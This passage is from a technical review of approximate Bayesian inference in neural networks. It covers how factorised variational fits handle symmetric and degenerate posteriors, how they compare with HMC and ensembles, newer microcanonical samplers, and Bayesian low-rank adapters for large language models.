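For any given product m_a m_b > 0, equal means give the lowest value. Write u for their common square, which is also E[ab] under q. The divergence becomes

(λ/2)[ (u + s²)² − 2cu ] + u + s² − log s²,

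which is strictly convex in u and s² together, so it has one minimum over u ≥ 0. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

λ(u + s²) = λc − 1 and λ(u + s²) + 1 = 1/s².

Substituting the first equation into the second leaves λc = 1/s², and so

s² = 1/(λc), E[ab] = c − 1/λ − 1/(λc).

The posterior peaks where ab = c − 1/λ, so the prior accounts for the first subtraction and the width of q accounts for the second.

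This solution requires E[ab] to be positive, which means λ > (1 + c)/c². For c = 1, λ must exceed 2. Below the threshold, the minimum is at u = 0, so the mean prediction is zero, and s² solves λs⁴ + s² = 1. This equation does not contain c, so the fit is the same for every observed average too small to cross the threshold. The table compares this fit with the exact posterior, integrated numerically, for c = 1.

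| λ | Exact mean of ab | Fitted mean of ab | Fitted centre of (a, b) | Fitted s² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.50 | ±(0.71, 0.71) | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.80 | ±(0.89, 0.89) | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | ±(0.99, 0.99) | 0.01 |

For this model, q can't both recover the posterior mean and learn from the data. In the first two rows, the minimiser is unique and has exactly the posterior mean, but it predicts zero regardless of the data. In the last three rows, there are two minimisers, and both predict well, but neither has the posterior mean.

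For a single product, the threshold is fairly low. The standard error of the observed average is 1/√λ, so the fit becomes nonzero once c exceeds √(1 + c) standard errors, which is 1.41 standard errors at c = 1. The loss is greater in models that combine many weak products.

### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation has the same algebra on a larger scale. It models a table of ratings as UVᵀ plus noise, up to a constant factor, where each row of U describes a user and each row of V an item by k traits. Applying the same rotation to the traits in U and V leaves UVᵀ unchanged. *Symmetrized Variational Inference* (Moore, 2016) describes how a factorised Gaussian ends up at the origin when it is fitted to several equivalent solutions. In the one-product case with an observation of 1.5, Moore's fit was centred at zero. The formula above predicts this for unit noise, since 1.5 is below the threshold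 of c = 1.62.

Moore also fitted a sum of two such products to an observation of 2. The average prediction was 1.30 under the true posterior and 0.44 under the factorised fit. Extending the calculation above to two products, with unit noise and a shared variance, also gives 0.44 for the fit, but direct integration gives 1.16 for the true posterior. The fit's average prediction is less than half of either value for the true posterior.

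For whole matrices, the factorised fit shrinks each singular value of the predicted table and sets the weak ones to zero, so it uses fewer traits than the model allows. Moore corrects this by averaging q over all the rotations. The averaged distribution q̃ has the target's symmetry, and its ELBO equals the original ELBO plus KL(q||q̃). This extra term is zero when q is a round Gaussian at the origin and grows as q moves away, so it offsets the pull towards zero. On 80 synthetic 40 × 40 matrices with 20 traits and considerable noise, the symmetrised fit kept all the traits and reconstructed the true ratings better than the factorised fit or the posterior peak. The method required q to have the same variance in every direction.

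### Fits that fall between two copies

Gelberg and colleagues studied the same problem for permuted hidden units. In their two-peak experiment, the fit left the midpoint when the separation between the peaks reached about five times their standard deviation (1.25 for a standard deviation of 0.25, 5 for 1, and 10 for 2). Averaging over two different explanations of the data that lie that close may do little harm. But the midpoint between two permuted copies of the same network usually fits worse than either copy.

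They showed this with the function ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x), trained on data from α|x|. The two solutions, (α, −α) and (−α, α), are the same network with its units swapped. A factorised Gaussian q settled between them, near weights for which the output is zero everywhere. Symmetrising q by averaging it over the two orderings moved the Gaussian onto one solution. At α = 0.2 the test error fell from 0.18 to 0.12, but the standard deviations over ten seeds were 0.19 and 0.16. At α = 0.05 the errors were 0.11 and 0.09, and predicting zero everywhere would have given about 0.083. The higher symmetrised ELBO is better evidence for the method than these errors.

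Do real networks have copies that close together? Gelberg and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer of h units, some reordering moves the weight vector w by at most a multiple of

(inputs + outputs)/log h × ‖w‖,

so the nearest copy gets relatively closer as the layer widens. The proof is a packing argument. All h! copies lie at the same distance from the origin. If every pair were far apart, one could draw disjoint balls around the copies, and their combined volume would exceed that of the larger ball that contains them.

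The bound is very weak for networks with many inputs. Two copies are always at most 2‖w‖ apart, and the bound improves on this only when log(h!) exceeds the number of weights. That requires a little over 50 hidden units for a network with one input and one output, but more than 10^345 for the digit classifiers below, which have 784 inputs and 10 outputs.

A simpler argument does better. Swapping the two units with the smallest weights moves w by at most √(8/h) ‖w‖, regardless of the number of inputs. For 1,000 units, this is 9% of w's length. But interpolation depends on the distance relative to the width of the peaks, and that ratio need not shrink. Suppose each unit has 795 weights of typical size 1, and the posterior standard deviations are at most 1. Two unrelated units then differ by about 40, and swapping them moves w by about 56, more than ten times the threshold. Interpolation is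 more plausible when the swapped units have nearly equal weights or the network has few inputs.

The gains on real data were small. Gelberg and colleagues trained one-hidden-layer classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with and without symmetrisation.

| Hidden units | Factorised fit | Symmetrised, 20 orderings | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 88.38% | 88.41% | 0.03 |
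| 10 | 93.22% | 93.22% | 0.00 |
| 20 | 94.84% | 94.91% | 0.07 |
| 30 | 95.43% | 95.55% | 0.12 |

The gain at 30 units is several times the variation between seeds, and Gelberg and colleagues take its growth with width as support for their theorem. Symmetrising a given q doesn't change its predictions, because reordered networks compute the same function. It can therefore help only by changing which q training reaches. Once the copies of q no longer overlap, the correction to the ELBO is a constant, log(h!), and has no effect on training.

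The estimator may also miss the copies that matter. Summing over all 30! orderings is infeasible, so the method draws a few at random. A random reordering of 30 units leaves only one in place on average, whereas the nearest copies are likely to differ by a single swap. Gelberg and colleagues suggest drawing nearby copies more often, and they report that the estimator becomes noisier as the network grows.

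### Why wide factorised fits ignore the data

Redundant weights cause trouble even when the posterior has only one peak. *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues, 2022) analyses a linear model whose prediction is the average of K weights. The prior variance of each weight is proportional to K, so that the prior over predictions is the same for every K. Adding an amount to one weight and subtracting it from another does not change the prediction. The data therefore constrain only one direction out of K, and the exact posterior is a Gaussian with small correlations between all the weights.

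With ten observations, and with the noise variance and the prediction's prior variance both set to 1, the exact posterior variance of the prediction is 1/11, or about 0.09. A factorised fit with K weights gives 1/(1 + 10/K), which is 0.50 for ten weights, 0.91 for a hundred and 0.99 for a thousand, almost the same as the prior variance.

Kurle and colleagues explain this through what they call the invariance gap. They start from a factorised q and average it over all the shifts that leave the likelihood unchanged. The averaged distribution makes the same predictions, but its ELBO differs from that of q by the KL divergence between the two distributions. In the example above, with every observation equal to 1, the gap for the q whose average is the exact posterior grows by 0.74 with each weight after the first. The best factorised fit has a KL divergence from the prior of at most 10 here,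 because otherwise the prior would have a higher ELBO. With more than about 14 weights, the best fit therefore cannot be the q that predicts correctly. The gap is zero when q equals the prior, so the optimiser moves q towards the prior.

They describe the outcome as a collapse to the prior, and their formula for the optimal fit also moves the mean to the prior mean, which appears to be a mistake. The posterior is Gaussian, and a factorised fit to a Gaussian always has the exact mean, so in this linear model the average prediction stays correct for every K and only the variance reverts to the prior.

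In a network with hidden layers, the average prediction also reverts to the prior's. Coker and colleagues prove this for activations such as tanh, with Gaussian noise and standard normal priors. As the layers widen, the predictions of the best factorised Gaussian fit converge to those of the prior, apart from a constant if the output has a bias. The exact posterior instead converges to the posterior of a Gaussian process, which does learn from the data.

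The argument is simplest for one hidden layer of M units, where the output is (1/√M) Σ v_m φ(u_m·x). Under a factorised q, its mean is

(1/√M) Σ E[v_m] E[φ(u_m·x)].

For an odd function φ, the second factor is zero when u_m has mean zero, so both layers need non-zero means to produce a non-zero prediction. These means add half the sum of their squares to the KL divergence from the prior. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean prediction is at most a constant times KL(q||prior)/√M. The divergence stays bounded as M grows, again because the best fit must do at least as well as the prior, so the mean prediction goes to zero. In an example with two observations, −1 and 1, the mean prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior mean once the layer had more than 1,000 units.

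As in the two-weight model, the fit approaches the correct posterior mean as it stops learning. With an odd activation, symmetry under sign flips makes the exact posterior mean of the hidden-layer weights zero, and the fitted means also converge to zero.

Kobialka and colleagues calculate that the information in the exact posterior is in the covariances between weights. They take a linear network with M units and output Σ a_m b_m, and suppose that the data fix this output at β. Each weight then has mean zero and nearly its prior variance, and each pair a_m, b_m has covariance β/M. With 1,000 units, standard normal priors and β = 1, the correlation within each pair is about 0.001. The thousand covariances add up to the whole prediction, but a factorised fit sets them all to zero.

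The theorem does not apply to ReLU networks because the average output of a ReLU unit is positive even when its weights have mean zero. Raising the mean of every output weight by 1/√M gives a prediction that varies with x and adds a total of one half to the KL, however wide the layer. Coker and colleagues use this to construct a data set on which a wide ReLU fit does not revert to the prior. On the other data sets they tried, wider ReLU networks still fitted less well, though it was unclear whether the networks were converging to the prior. Their numerical bounds are too loose to apply to networks of ordinary width.

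### The shape of a single mode

A fit to one copy might still be accurate if the posterior around that copy were close to even or elliptical. We can make a first check in the two-weight model with c = 1 and λ = 10, keeping only the half of the posterior with a > 0, which contains one of the two copies. On that half, a has mean 1.00 and variance 0.26, whereas the fit gives a mean of 0.89 and a variance of 0.10. The fitted mean is too low by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the fitted variance is less than 40% of the true variance.

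The posterior around the peak is a curved ridge, because all the points with ab = 1 fit the data equally well. This curvature means the posterior is not symmetric under reflection through its peak. When λ = 100, for example, the peak is almost at (1, 1). The point (1.5, 0.67) lies on the ridge, but its reflection through (1, 1) is (0.5, 1.33), where the product ab is only 0.67 and the posterior density is about 185 times lower than at (1.5, 0.67).

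For adapters of higher rank, the posterior may have no isolated peak. At rank 2, rotating the adapter's two components through 180 degrees takes (B, A) to (−B, −A), and the posterior density stays constant throughout the rotation, so each full-rank solution lies on a closed ring of equally probable solutions. At rank 8, the rotations form a 28-dimensional family for each adapted matrix. The exact posterior is symmetric about zero, the centre of these rings, but not about any point on them.

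Hitchcock and Hoogland measure such flatness by the volume of weight space in which the loss is within ε of its minimum. Around an ordinary minimum with d weights, this volume shrinks like ε^(d/2) as ε goes to zero. Around a degenerate minimum, it shrinks more slowly. The exponent of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors in the volume, is the local learning coefficient. For the two-weight model with c = 1, the coefficient is ½ instead of d/2 = 1, because the data constrain only one direction.

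The exact coefficients are known for deep linear networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland ran five samplers on such networks, with up to about 100 million weights, and with a suitable step size the estimates matched the exact values on average. A degenerate posterior can still be symmetric about its center, as a Gaussian is when some of its directions are as wide as the prior. So although a low coefficient rules out the usual large-sample Gaussian approximation, it doesn't by itself show that the mean of a local fit is wrong.

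The largest direct measurements come from Kobialka and colleagues, who drew up to 10 million posterior samples from small networks, using as many as 10,000 chains. In the smallest networks, the distributions of single weights had several peaks. In wider ones, many were smooth, centred on zero and close to the Gaussian prior. This was clearest in the middle layers, while distributions in the first and last layers often still had several peaks or were very narrow.

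They attribute the resemblance to flat directions. Near a good solution, some small changes to the weights have no first-order effect on any training output. A network with a million weights and 50,000 scalar training outputs has at least 950,000 such independent directions. In a local Gaussian approximation to the posterior, the variance along each of these directions equals the prior variance. This approximation treats the flat directions as straight, but the ridge in the two-weight model is straight only over short distances.

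Neither result shows that the posterior is elliptical within one mode. The plotted distributions combine chains that started in different places, so they mix many copies, and each weight can have a smooth distribution even when the joint distribution is complicated. Kobialka and colleagues found intricate correlations in the same samples and concluded that the prior-like shapes probably come from looking at one weight at a time. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used reflection to measure the symmetry of a network's posterior within a single mode, as Margossian and Saul did for statistical models. The claim that a local Gaussian fit has the right local mean is therefore still an assumption.

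## From errors in the weights to errors in the predictions

An error in the weight distribution matters to a user only if it changes the network's outputs, and some errors do not. If two weights enter the network only through their sum, an approximation can give their difference any distribution without affecting a prediction. Missing equivalent copies of a solution is also harmless, because every copy makes the same predictions. Other errors look minor in each weight but cause large errors in the output.

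To see which errors reach the output, expand it around w̄, the mean of the posterior near one solution:

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w̄) + g(x)ᵀ(w − w̄) + ½ (w − w̄)ᵀ H(x) (w − w̄).

Here g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, and H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives. Suppose q has exactly the right mean w̄ but has covariance Σ_q instead of Σ. To leading order,

error in the mean prediction ≈ ½ tr[ H(x)(Σ_q − Σ) ],

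error in the predictive variance ≈ g(x)ᵀ(Σ_q − Σ) g(x).

H is zero in a model that is linear in its weights, but in a nonlinear network the mean prediction also depends on the covariance. For example, a ReLU unit whose input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has an average output of 0.40. A fit with the right mean but a variance 11 times too small gives an average of 0.12.

The variance error depends on the input through g(x). Moving the weights in some direction may barely change the predictions at the training inputs but greatly change the prediction at a new input. The predictive uncertainty at the new input then comes mostly from that direction.

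### A hundred weights and one observation

A small linear example shows how large these errors can be. Take a network with 100 weights, keep only the linear term, and give each weight a normal prior with precision 1. Make one observation with precision 1000 at an input where every entry of the gradient g is 0.1, so that g has length 1. The posterior is Gaussian with precision matrix

Λ = I + 1000 g gᵀ.

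The posterior precision matrix has diagonal entries 1 + 1000 × 0.01 = 11, so the factorised reverse-KL fit gives each weight a variance of 1/11. The fit's mean is exact. At the observed input, its output variance is 1/11 and the exact value is 1/1001, so the fit is too uncertain there, with a variance about 91 times too large. For an input whose gradient also has length 1 but is orthogonal to g, the gradient at the observed input, the observation carries no information about the output and the exact variance is still 1. The fit again gives 1/11, which is 11 times too small and makes it overconfident where there are no data.

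In the exact posterior, each weight has variance 0.99, almost the same as in the prior, and each pair of weights has a correlation of about −0.01. But the negative covariances of all 4,950 pairs together cancel almost all the variance of the output at the observed input. A factorised fit can reduce that variance only by shrinking the variance of every weight, which also reduces the output variance everywhere else. Minimising forward KL instead would keep the weight variances at 0.99, which makes the variance nearly right in the orthogonal directions but 991 times too large at the observation.

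The fit is overconfident for most inputs. If an input's gradient has length 1 and makes an angle θ with g, the exact variance is about sin²θ. The fit gives a variance of 1/11 for every θ, which is too small once θ exceeds about 17 degrees.

More data makes the fit better at the observed inputs and worse elsewhere. Suppose n observations have mutually orthogonal gradients with entries of 0.1 or −0.1. Each diagonal entry of the precision matrix is then 1 + 10n.

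| Observations | Fitted variance of each weight | Output variance at observed inputs, fit ÷ exact | Output variance in unobserved directions, fit ÷ exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/11 | 91 | 1/11 |
| 10 | 1/101 | 9.9 | 1/101 |
| 50 | 1/501 | 2.0 | 1/501 |
| 99 | 1/991 | 1.01 | 1/991 |

A test set that resembles the training data would mostly show the improvement in the third column. Finding the errors in the last column would require testing on unfamiliar inputs.

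In a classifier, a wrong variance also changes the predicted probabilities. Suppose the exact posterior over the log-odds at an unfamiliar input is Gaussian with mean 3 and standard deviation 3. Averaging over this posterior gives a probability of 0.81. A fit with the right mean and a variance 11 times too small gives 0.93, close to the 0.95 from a single network at the mean weights.

### Missing uncertainty between clusters of data

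A similar failure occurs in nonlinear networks. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a factorised Gaussian cannot always give predictions that are much more uncertain between two clusters of data than at the clusters. The theorem holds for every factorised Gaussian, so a better prior or optimiser cannot remove the limit.

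If two inputs lie on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it, then the output variance at any point on the line closer to the origin than both inputs is at most the sum of the variances at the two inputs. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.1 at both inputs, it is at most about 0.14 at such a point. The same bound holds along a line parallel to one of the coordinate axes, for points closer than both inputs to the plane where that coordinate is zero.

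The proof starts from the output, f(x) = Σ wᵢψ(aᵢ(x)) + b, where aᵢ(x) is the input to hidden unit i and ψ is the ReLU function. If we hold the first layer's weights fixed, the variance is

Σ Var(wᵢ) ψ(aᵢ(x))² + Var(b).

Each squared term is zero on one side of a boundary and rises quadratically on the other, so the sum is convex in x and cannot peak between the two clusters. Randomness in the first layer adds a further term, which need not be convex, but Foong and colleagues show that the bound still holds. If the output weights were correlated, the variance would also contain terms 2 Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ) ψ(aᵢ)ψ(aⱼ). These can be negative at the data and small elsewhere, which is how the exact posterior in the 100-weight example had low variance only at the observation.

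They proved a stricter result for Monte Carlo dropout, a popular method that switches off hidden units at random during prediction and treats the spread of the resulting predictions as uncertainty. If the inputs are never switched off, the variance is convex in x, so between two points it can never exceed the larger of its values at those points.

The exact posterior has no such limit. Foong and colleagues studied a network with 50 hidden units on two clusters of two-dimensional inputs. They sampled its posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which uses gradients to make long moves through weight space, and computed the exact predictions of the Gaussian process that the network converges to as its width grows. The two sets of predictions agreed closely, and both had much larger variance between the clusters than at them. Predictions from the factorised fit and dropout were as confident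 between the clusters as at the data.

An earlier paper, *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), found that the linearised Laplace approximation, a much older method, does far better in this respect. It also found that the usual splits of the standard regression data sets do not adequately test for the problem.

### What depth makes possible

The limit disappears with a second hidden layer. Foong and colleagues prove that a wide enough ReLU network with two hidden layers and a factorised Gaussian over its weights can approximate any continuous mean function m(x) and any continuous variance function v(x) on a bounded region. In their construction, nearly all the weights are almost fixed. One unit in the second layer computes m(x), up to a constant, and another computes √v(x). The output weight of the √v(x) unit has mean 0 and variance 1, so it alone supplies the required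 variance.

*Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) proves a stronger version. With two hidden layers and unlimited width, a factorised distribution can match the whole predictive density at each input, not just its mean and variance, under mild continuity conditions. Part of the network generates a random number, and the rest approximates the function that converts it into a draw from the desired distribution.

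They also explain how extra layers can replace correlations between weights. If a linear network multiplies three weight matrices, M = ABC, and only the entries of B are random, independent and of variance 1, then

Cov(Mᵢⱼ, Mₖₗ) = (AAᵀ)ᵢₖ (CᵀC)ⱼₗ.

The entries of M are correlated because they share the same random entries of B. Their covariance has the form that many structured approximations impose directly on a weight matrix. Farquhar and colleagues proved a more limited, local result for networks with piecewise-linear activations. If such a network has at least three weight layers, every pair of entries in the equivalent matrix can be correlated. The result excludes ordinary ReLU because its output can be exactly zero, but they expect it to hold for ReLU in practice.

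An extra layer could repair the 100-weight example completely. Write w = Az, where the entries of z are independent with variance 1, and let A be the fixed matrix

A = I − (1 − 1/√1001) g gᵀ.

Then w has exactly the posterior covariance. But the 10,000 entries of A are now weights too, and holding them nearly fixed increases the KL divergence from the prior. A Gaussian with mean 0 and 1% of the prior standard deviation adds 4.1 per entry, or about 41,000 for the whole matrix. In the original model, the factorised fit's ELBO is only 116 below the best possible value. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that one observation would not be enough to lead the optimiser to this solution.

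Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their construction may need very wide networks and very small weight variances, which could give a poor ELBO. They also note that their theorem does not show that variational inference will find such a fit.

### Whether variational inference finds the good fits

Foong and colleagues tested this on the two-cluster data with networks of increasing depth. At 300 points along a line through the clusters, they divided the standard deviation under the infinite-width Gaussian process by the standard deviation under the fit. As in the 100-weight example, the factorised fit was somewhat underconfident at the clusters and often overconfident by a factor of ten between them. Greater depth did not help. For one and two hidden layers, they confirmed with HMC that the Gaussian process was a good reference. For deeper networks, they could not be sure that HMC had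 converged, so the comparison there relies on the infinite-width limit.

In another test, they first adjusted the factorised distribution until its predictions had the right variance between the clusters, then maximised the ELBO from there. The extra variance between the clusters disappeared. Because the optimiser started at the good fit and moved away, the problem was not merely a failure to find it.

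The missing uncertainty also has practical consequences. Foong and colleagues used a naval propulsion data set with 14 inputs and 11,934 examples. They started with five labelled examples and labelled 50 more, each time choosing the unlabelled example with the highest predictive variance. The table compares the resulting test error with the error after labelling 50 examples at random. Always predicting zero would give an error of about 1.

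| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, highest variance | Gaussian process, random | Factorised fit, highest variance | Factorised fit, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

With one hidden layer, choosing examples by the factorised fit's uncertainty worked much worse than choosing them at random. It selected nothing from many clusters of inputs, including those nearest the centre. With four layers, the two methods did about equally well, but partly because random selection gets worse with depth. At the same depth, the Gaussian process cut its error to about a third by using its own uncertainty.

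Farquhar and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion using a different measure. They ran HMC on networks with about 1,000 weights and one to ten hidden layers, trained to separate two interlocking half-moons of points. They then fitted a full-covariance Gaussian and a factorised Gaussian to a single mode of the samples. The factorised Gaussian was much worse in shallow networks, but the gap almost vanished as depth increased.

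This shows that some modes in deep networks are nearly factorised, though the design makes such modes easier to find. Each chain started at the optimum of a factorised variational fit, which is likely to lie near a mode that a factorised distribution can approximate well. The samples from the deepest networks were also poor, with test accuracy for ReLU networks falling from 99.1% with one hidden layer to 74.6% with ten.

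Farquhar and colleagues' evidence from large networks comes from benchmark scores on ImageNet, a data set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared factorised and correlated versions of SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights reached during training. In a DenseNet-161 network, both versions reached 78.6% accuracy, but the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.046 for the factorised version and 0.020 for the correlated one. In a ResNet-152, the factorised version was slightly more accurate, but its calibration error was again about twice as large, at 0.057 against 0.028. Farquhar and colleagues call these differences marginal, which is fair for accuracy but less so for uncertainty. A different factorised method, VOGN, had a lower calibration error than a correlated method in a ResNet-18, 0.029 against 0.080, but the two used different training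 algorithms.

The theorems in the two papers are compatible. Both groups agree that one hidden layer is too restrictive and that two can suffice in principle. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the one-layer bound weakens quickly in high dimensions. It extends from lines to boxes only by summing the variances at all the corners, and a box in ten dimensions has 1,024 corners. The bound also applies to the variance of a classifier's logits, not directly to the uncertainty in its decisions.

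The two groups disagree about what optimisation finds in deep networks. In a network with three hidden layers, Farquhar and colleagues showed a factorised fit whose uncertainty rose between two clusters of data, though it stayed below HMC's. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) repeats this example with the same qualification. Farquhar and colleagues obtained the result by tuning the balance between prior and data, whereas Foong and colleagues kept the standard ELBO. The example therefore shows that a deep factorised fit can have this uncertainty, but it does not contradict the finding that the standard ELBO removes it. For large classifiers, neither group compared the fit's predictions with those of the exact posterior.

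### Comparing predictions with a long HMC run

Izmailov and colleagues made that comparison in 2021. Their main image model was ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, trained on 40,960 small photographs from the ten-class CIFAR-10. They ran three HMC chains, discarding the first 50 samples of each and keeping the next 240. Each sample took 70,248 passes through the data, so the whole run took about 61 million passes.

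They compared predictive distributions using agreement and total variation. Agreement is the share of test images for which two methods choose the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two methods' class probabilities, averaged over the images. They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the test images with 16 kinds of corruption at several intensities. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two combined, so it shows how consistent the reference is across chains.

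| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| One trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Factorised VI | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Deep ensemble, 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% |
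| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% |

SGLD and SGHMC are samplers that save computation by estimating each gradient from a small batch of data. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained independently from different random starting weights.

Factorised VI matched HMC less closely than the other approximations did, but more closely than a single network. In total variation, it closed a little under half of the gap between the single network's distance from HMC and the HMC chains' distance from one another. The ensemble closed about two thirds of that gap, and cyclical SGHMC nearly four fifths.

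On the corrupted images, methods that approximated the posterior more closely were not necessarily more accurate. HMC was the least accurate method in the table, 4.5 percentage points behind factorised VI and 7.9 behind SGLD. The cyclical sampler was less accurate than SGLD, though closer to HMC. Good performance under distribution shift is therefore no evidence that an approximation matches the posterior. The exact posterior may itself predict poorly on such data.

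Calibration can mislead in the same way. On the ordinary test images, HMC's confidence tended to be lower than its accuracy. Factorised VI and the ensemble were more confident than HMC and better calibrated. HMC was slightly better than the ensemble when low confidence was used to detect images from another data set. When those images were house numbers, HMC scored 0.88 and the ensemble 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A specialised non-Bayesian detector scored 0.99.

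The reference itself may be incomplete. Izmailov and colleagues checked it with R̂, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and is close to 1 when the chains agree. R̂ was below 1.1 for 91% of the CIFAR-10 class probabilities and 98% of those from a second network that classified film reviews, but it was very large for some individual weights. The chains' predictions were therefore much more consistent than their weights, as expected if the chains were exploring different copies of similar solutions. But no diagnostic can rule out a region that every chain missed.

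### Why ensembles come close

The 100-weight example helps explain why an ensemble can be close to HMC without having an explicit posterior. If we draw each network's starting weights from the prior and train by gradient descent on the squared error alone, every gradient is a multiple of g, so training changes only the component of the weights along g. All the networks end up fitting the observation, and their other components keep their initial values. The variance across the ensemble is 0 at the observed input and 1 in every orthogonal direction, compared with exact values of 0.001 and 1. The ensemble is a far better approximation than the factorised fit.

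The result depends on how one trains the networks. With weight decay that matches the prior, the loss has a single minimum at the posterior mean. All the networks converge to it, so the ensemble has no variance anywhere. This fits the remark by Sommer and Rügamer that deep ensembles are a strong baseline but a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. In a nonlinear network, the members can end in different regions and make different predictions, even with weight decay.

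### Faster samplers

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a review from July 2026, still treats the 2021 HMC run as the gold standard. Benchmarks of newer samplers mostly report predictive scores instead of agreement with a reference.

Several of them use microcanonical Langevin dynamics. The sampler moves through weight space at constant speed. The gradient of the log posterior steers it towards more probable weights, and a little noise keeps changing its direction. In continuous time, the positions it visits follow the posterior, but a computer has to take finite steps, which introduce some bias. HMC corrects this bias by rejecting some moves, while the microcanonical samplers used for networks omit the correction and rely on steps small enough to keep the bias low.

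Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, start one such chain from each member of a deep ensemble, a method they call MILE. Each chain needs 120,000 gradient evaluations, compared with about 1.1 million for similar ensembles that use NUTS, a self-tuning form of HMC. On six regression data sets, with networks of two hidden layers of 16 units each, MILE had a higher average log predictive density on held-out data than either the plain ensemble or the NUTS version. On the protein data, the scores were −0.750 for MILE, −0.760 for NUTS and −1.024 for the ensemble. Training the ensemble took 12 minutes, and sampling added 20 minutes with MILE and 153 with NUTS.

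They also compared one network, one chain, an ensemble of networks and an ensemble of chains. The table gives their results for two convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The second number in each cell is the average log probability of the correct class.

| Weights | One network | One chain | Deep ensemble | MILE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7,452 | 74.2%, −0.725 | 76.7%, −0.684 | 86.3%, −0.486 | 88.5%, −0.430 |
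| 61,706 | 89.0%, −0.361 | 91.9%, −0.225 | 91.8%, −0.227 | 92.5%, −0.216 |

In the smaller network, most of the gain comes from combining runs from different starting points, but in the larger one a single chain does as well as the whole ensemble. Izmailov and colleagues likewise found that, for a fixed amount of computation, two or three HMC chains did only slightly better than one on CIFAR-10. So in a large network, a variational fit may lose little by staying near one solution, and could lose more by failing to capture the shape of the posterior around it. But an HMC chain travels much further than a Gaussian fit can reach, so these results do not cleanly separate the two sources of loss.

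MILE still needs the full data set for every gradient. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) developed pSMILE, a version for small batches. Small batches make the gradient noisy, and noise that is stronger in some directions than in others biases the sampler. pSMILE rescales the weights to even out the noise, adjusts the step size, and rejects steps with unusually large numerical error. They tested it on a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights and on a vision transformer with 22 million, which classified a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

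| Method | ResNet-18 accuracy | ResNet-18 log predictive density | Transformer accuracy | Transformer log predictive density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep ensemble | 90.0% | −0.303 | 76.9% | −0.986 |
| SGHMC | 91.0% | −0.291 | 75.8% | −0.784 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 91.4% | −0.258 | 76.4% | −0.782 |
| pSMILE | 91.4% | −0.260 | 77.3% | −0.771 |

All three samplers improved the predicted probabilities more clearly than the accuracy. On the transformer, two of them were less accurate than the ensemble but had much better log predictive densities. pSMILE and cyclical SGLD were nearly tied on the ResNet. Neither this benchmark nor the one for MILE includes factorised VI, so they provide no new evidence on how it compares with the samplers.

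Such predictions may not require many chains. Kobialka and colleagues found that the log predictive density stopped improving after about 10 to 20 chains, for both a fully connected network and a convolutional one. The plateau would appear if the chains had covered the important predictions, but also if they had all missed the same region.

To test how close samplers get to the posterior, which can't be inferred from better scores, Sommer, Diao and colleagues used ten-dimensional targets with known answers and deliberately added strong noise to the gradients. On a stretched Gaussian with correlated noise, an early version of pSMILE with a fixed step size misestimated the average squared parameter by about 0.23 standard deviations of the squared parameter. The errors were 0.43 for SGLD and 0.48 for SGHMC, compared with 0.01 for the microcanonical sampler with exact gradients.

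## Bayesian uncertainty in large language models

Researchers who apply Bayesian methods to large language models usually freeze the pretrained weights and treat only a small fine-tuned part as uncertain, most often a low-rank adapter. Hardly anyone tries to approximate the posterior over all the weights. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test so far, compared nine ways of fine-tuning Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. When training data were scarce, the Bayesian methods were usually much better calibrated than plain fine-tuning. But temperature scaling, which divides a trained model's logits by one number tuned on held-out data, often did about as well as the Bayesian methods.

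### What the posterior leaves out

At rank 8, adapters on the query, value and output matrices of Llama 2 7B contain about 6 million numbers, less than 0.1% of the model. With frozen weights W₀ and adapter factors A and B, the predictive distribution is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W₀, A, B) p(A, B | D) dA dB,

where D contains only the fine-tuning data. W₀ is the same throughout the integral. If pretraining left the model with a false belief that the fine-tuning data never touch, every sampled adapter will probably share it, and the average will be about as confident as a single model.

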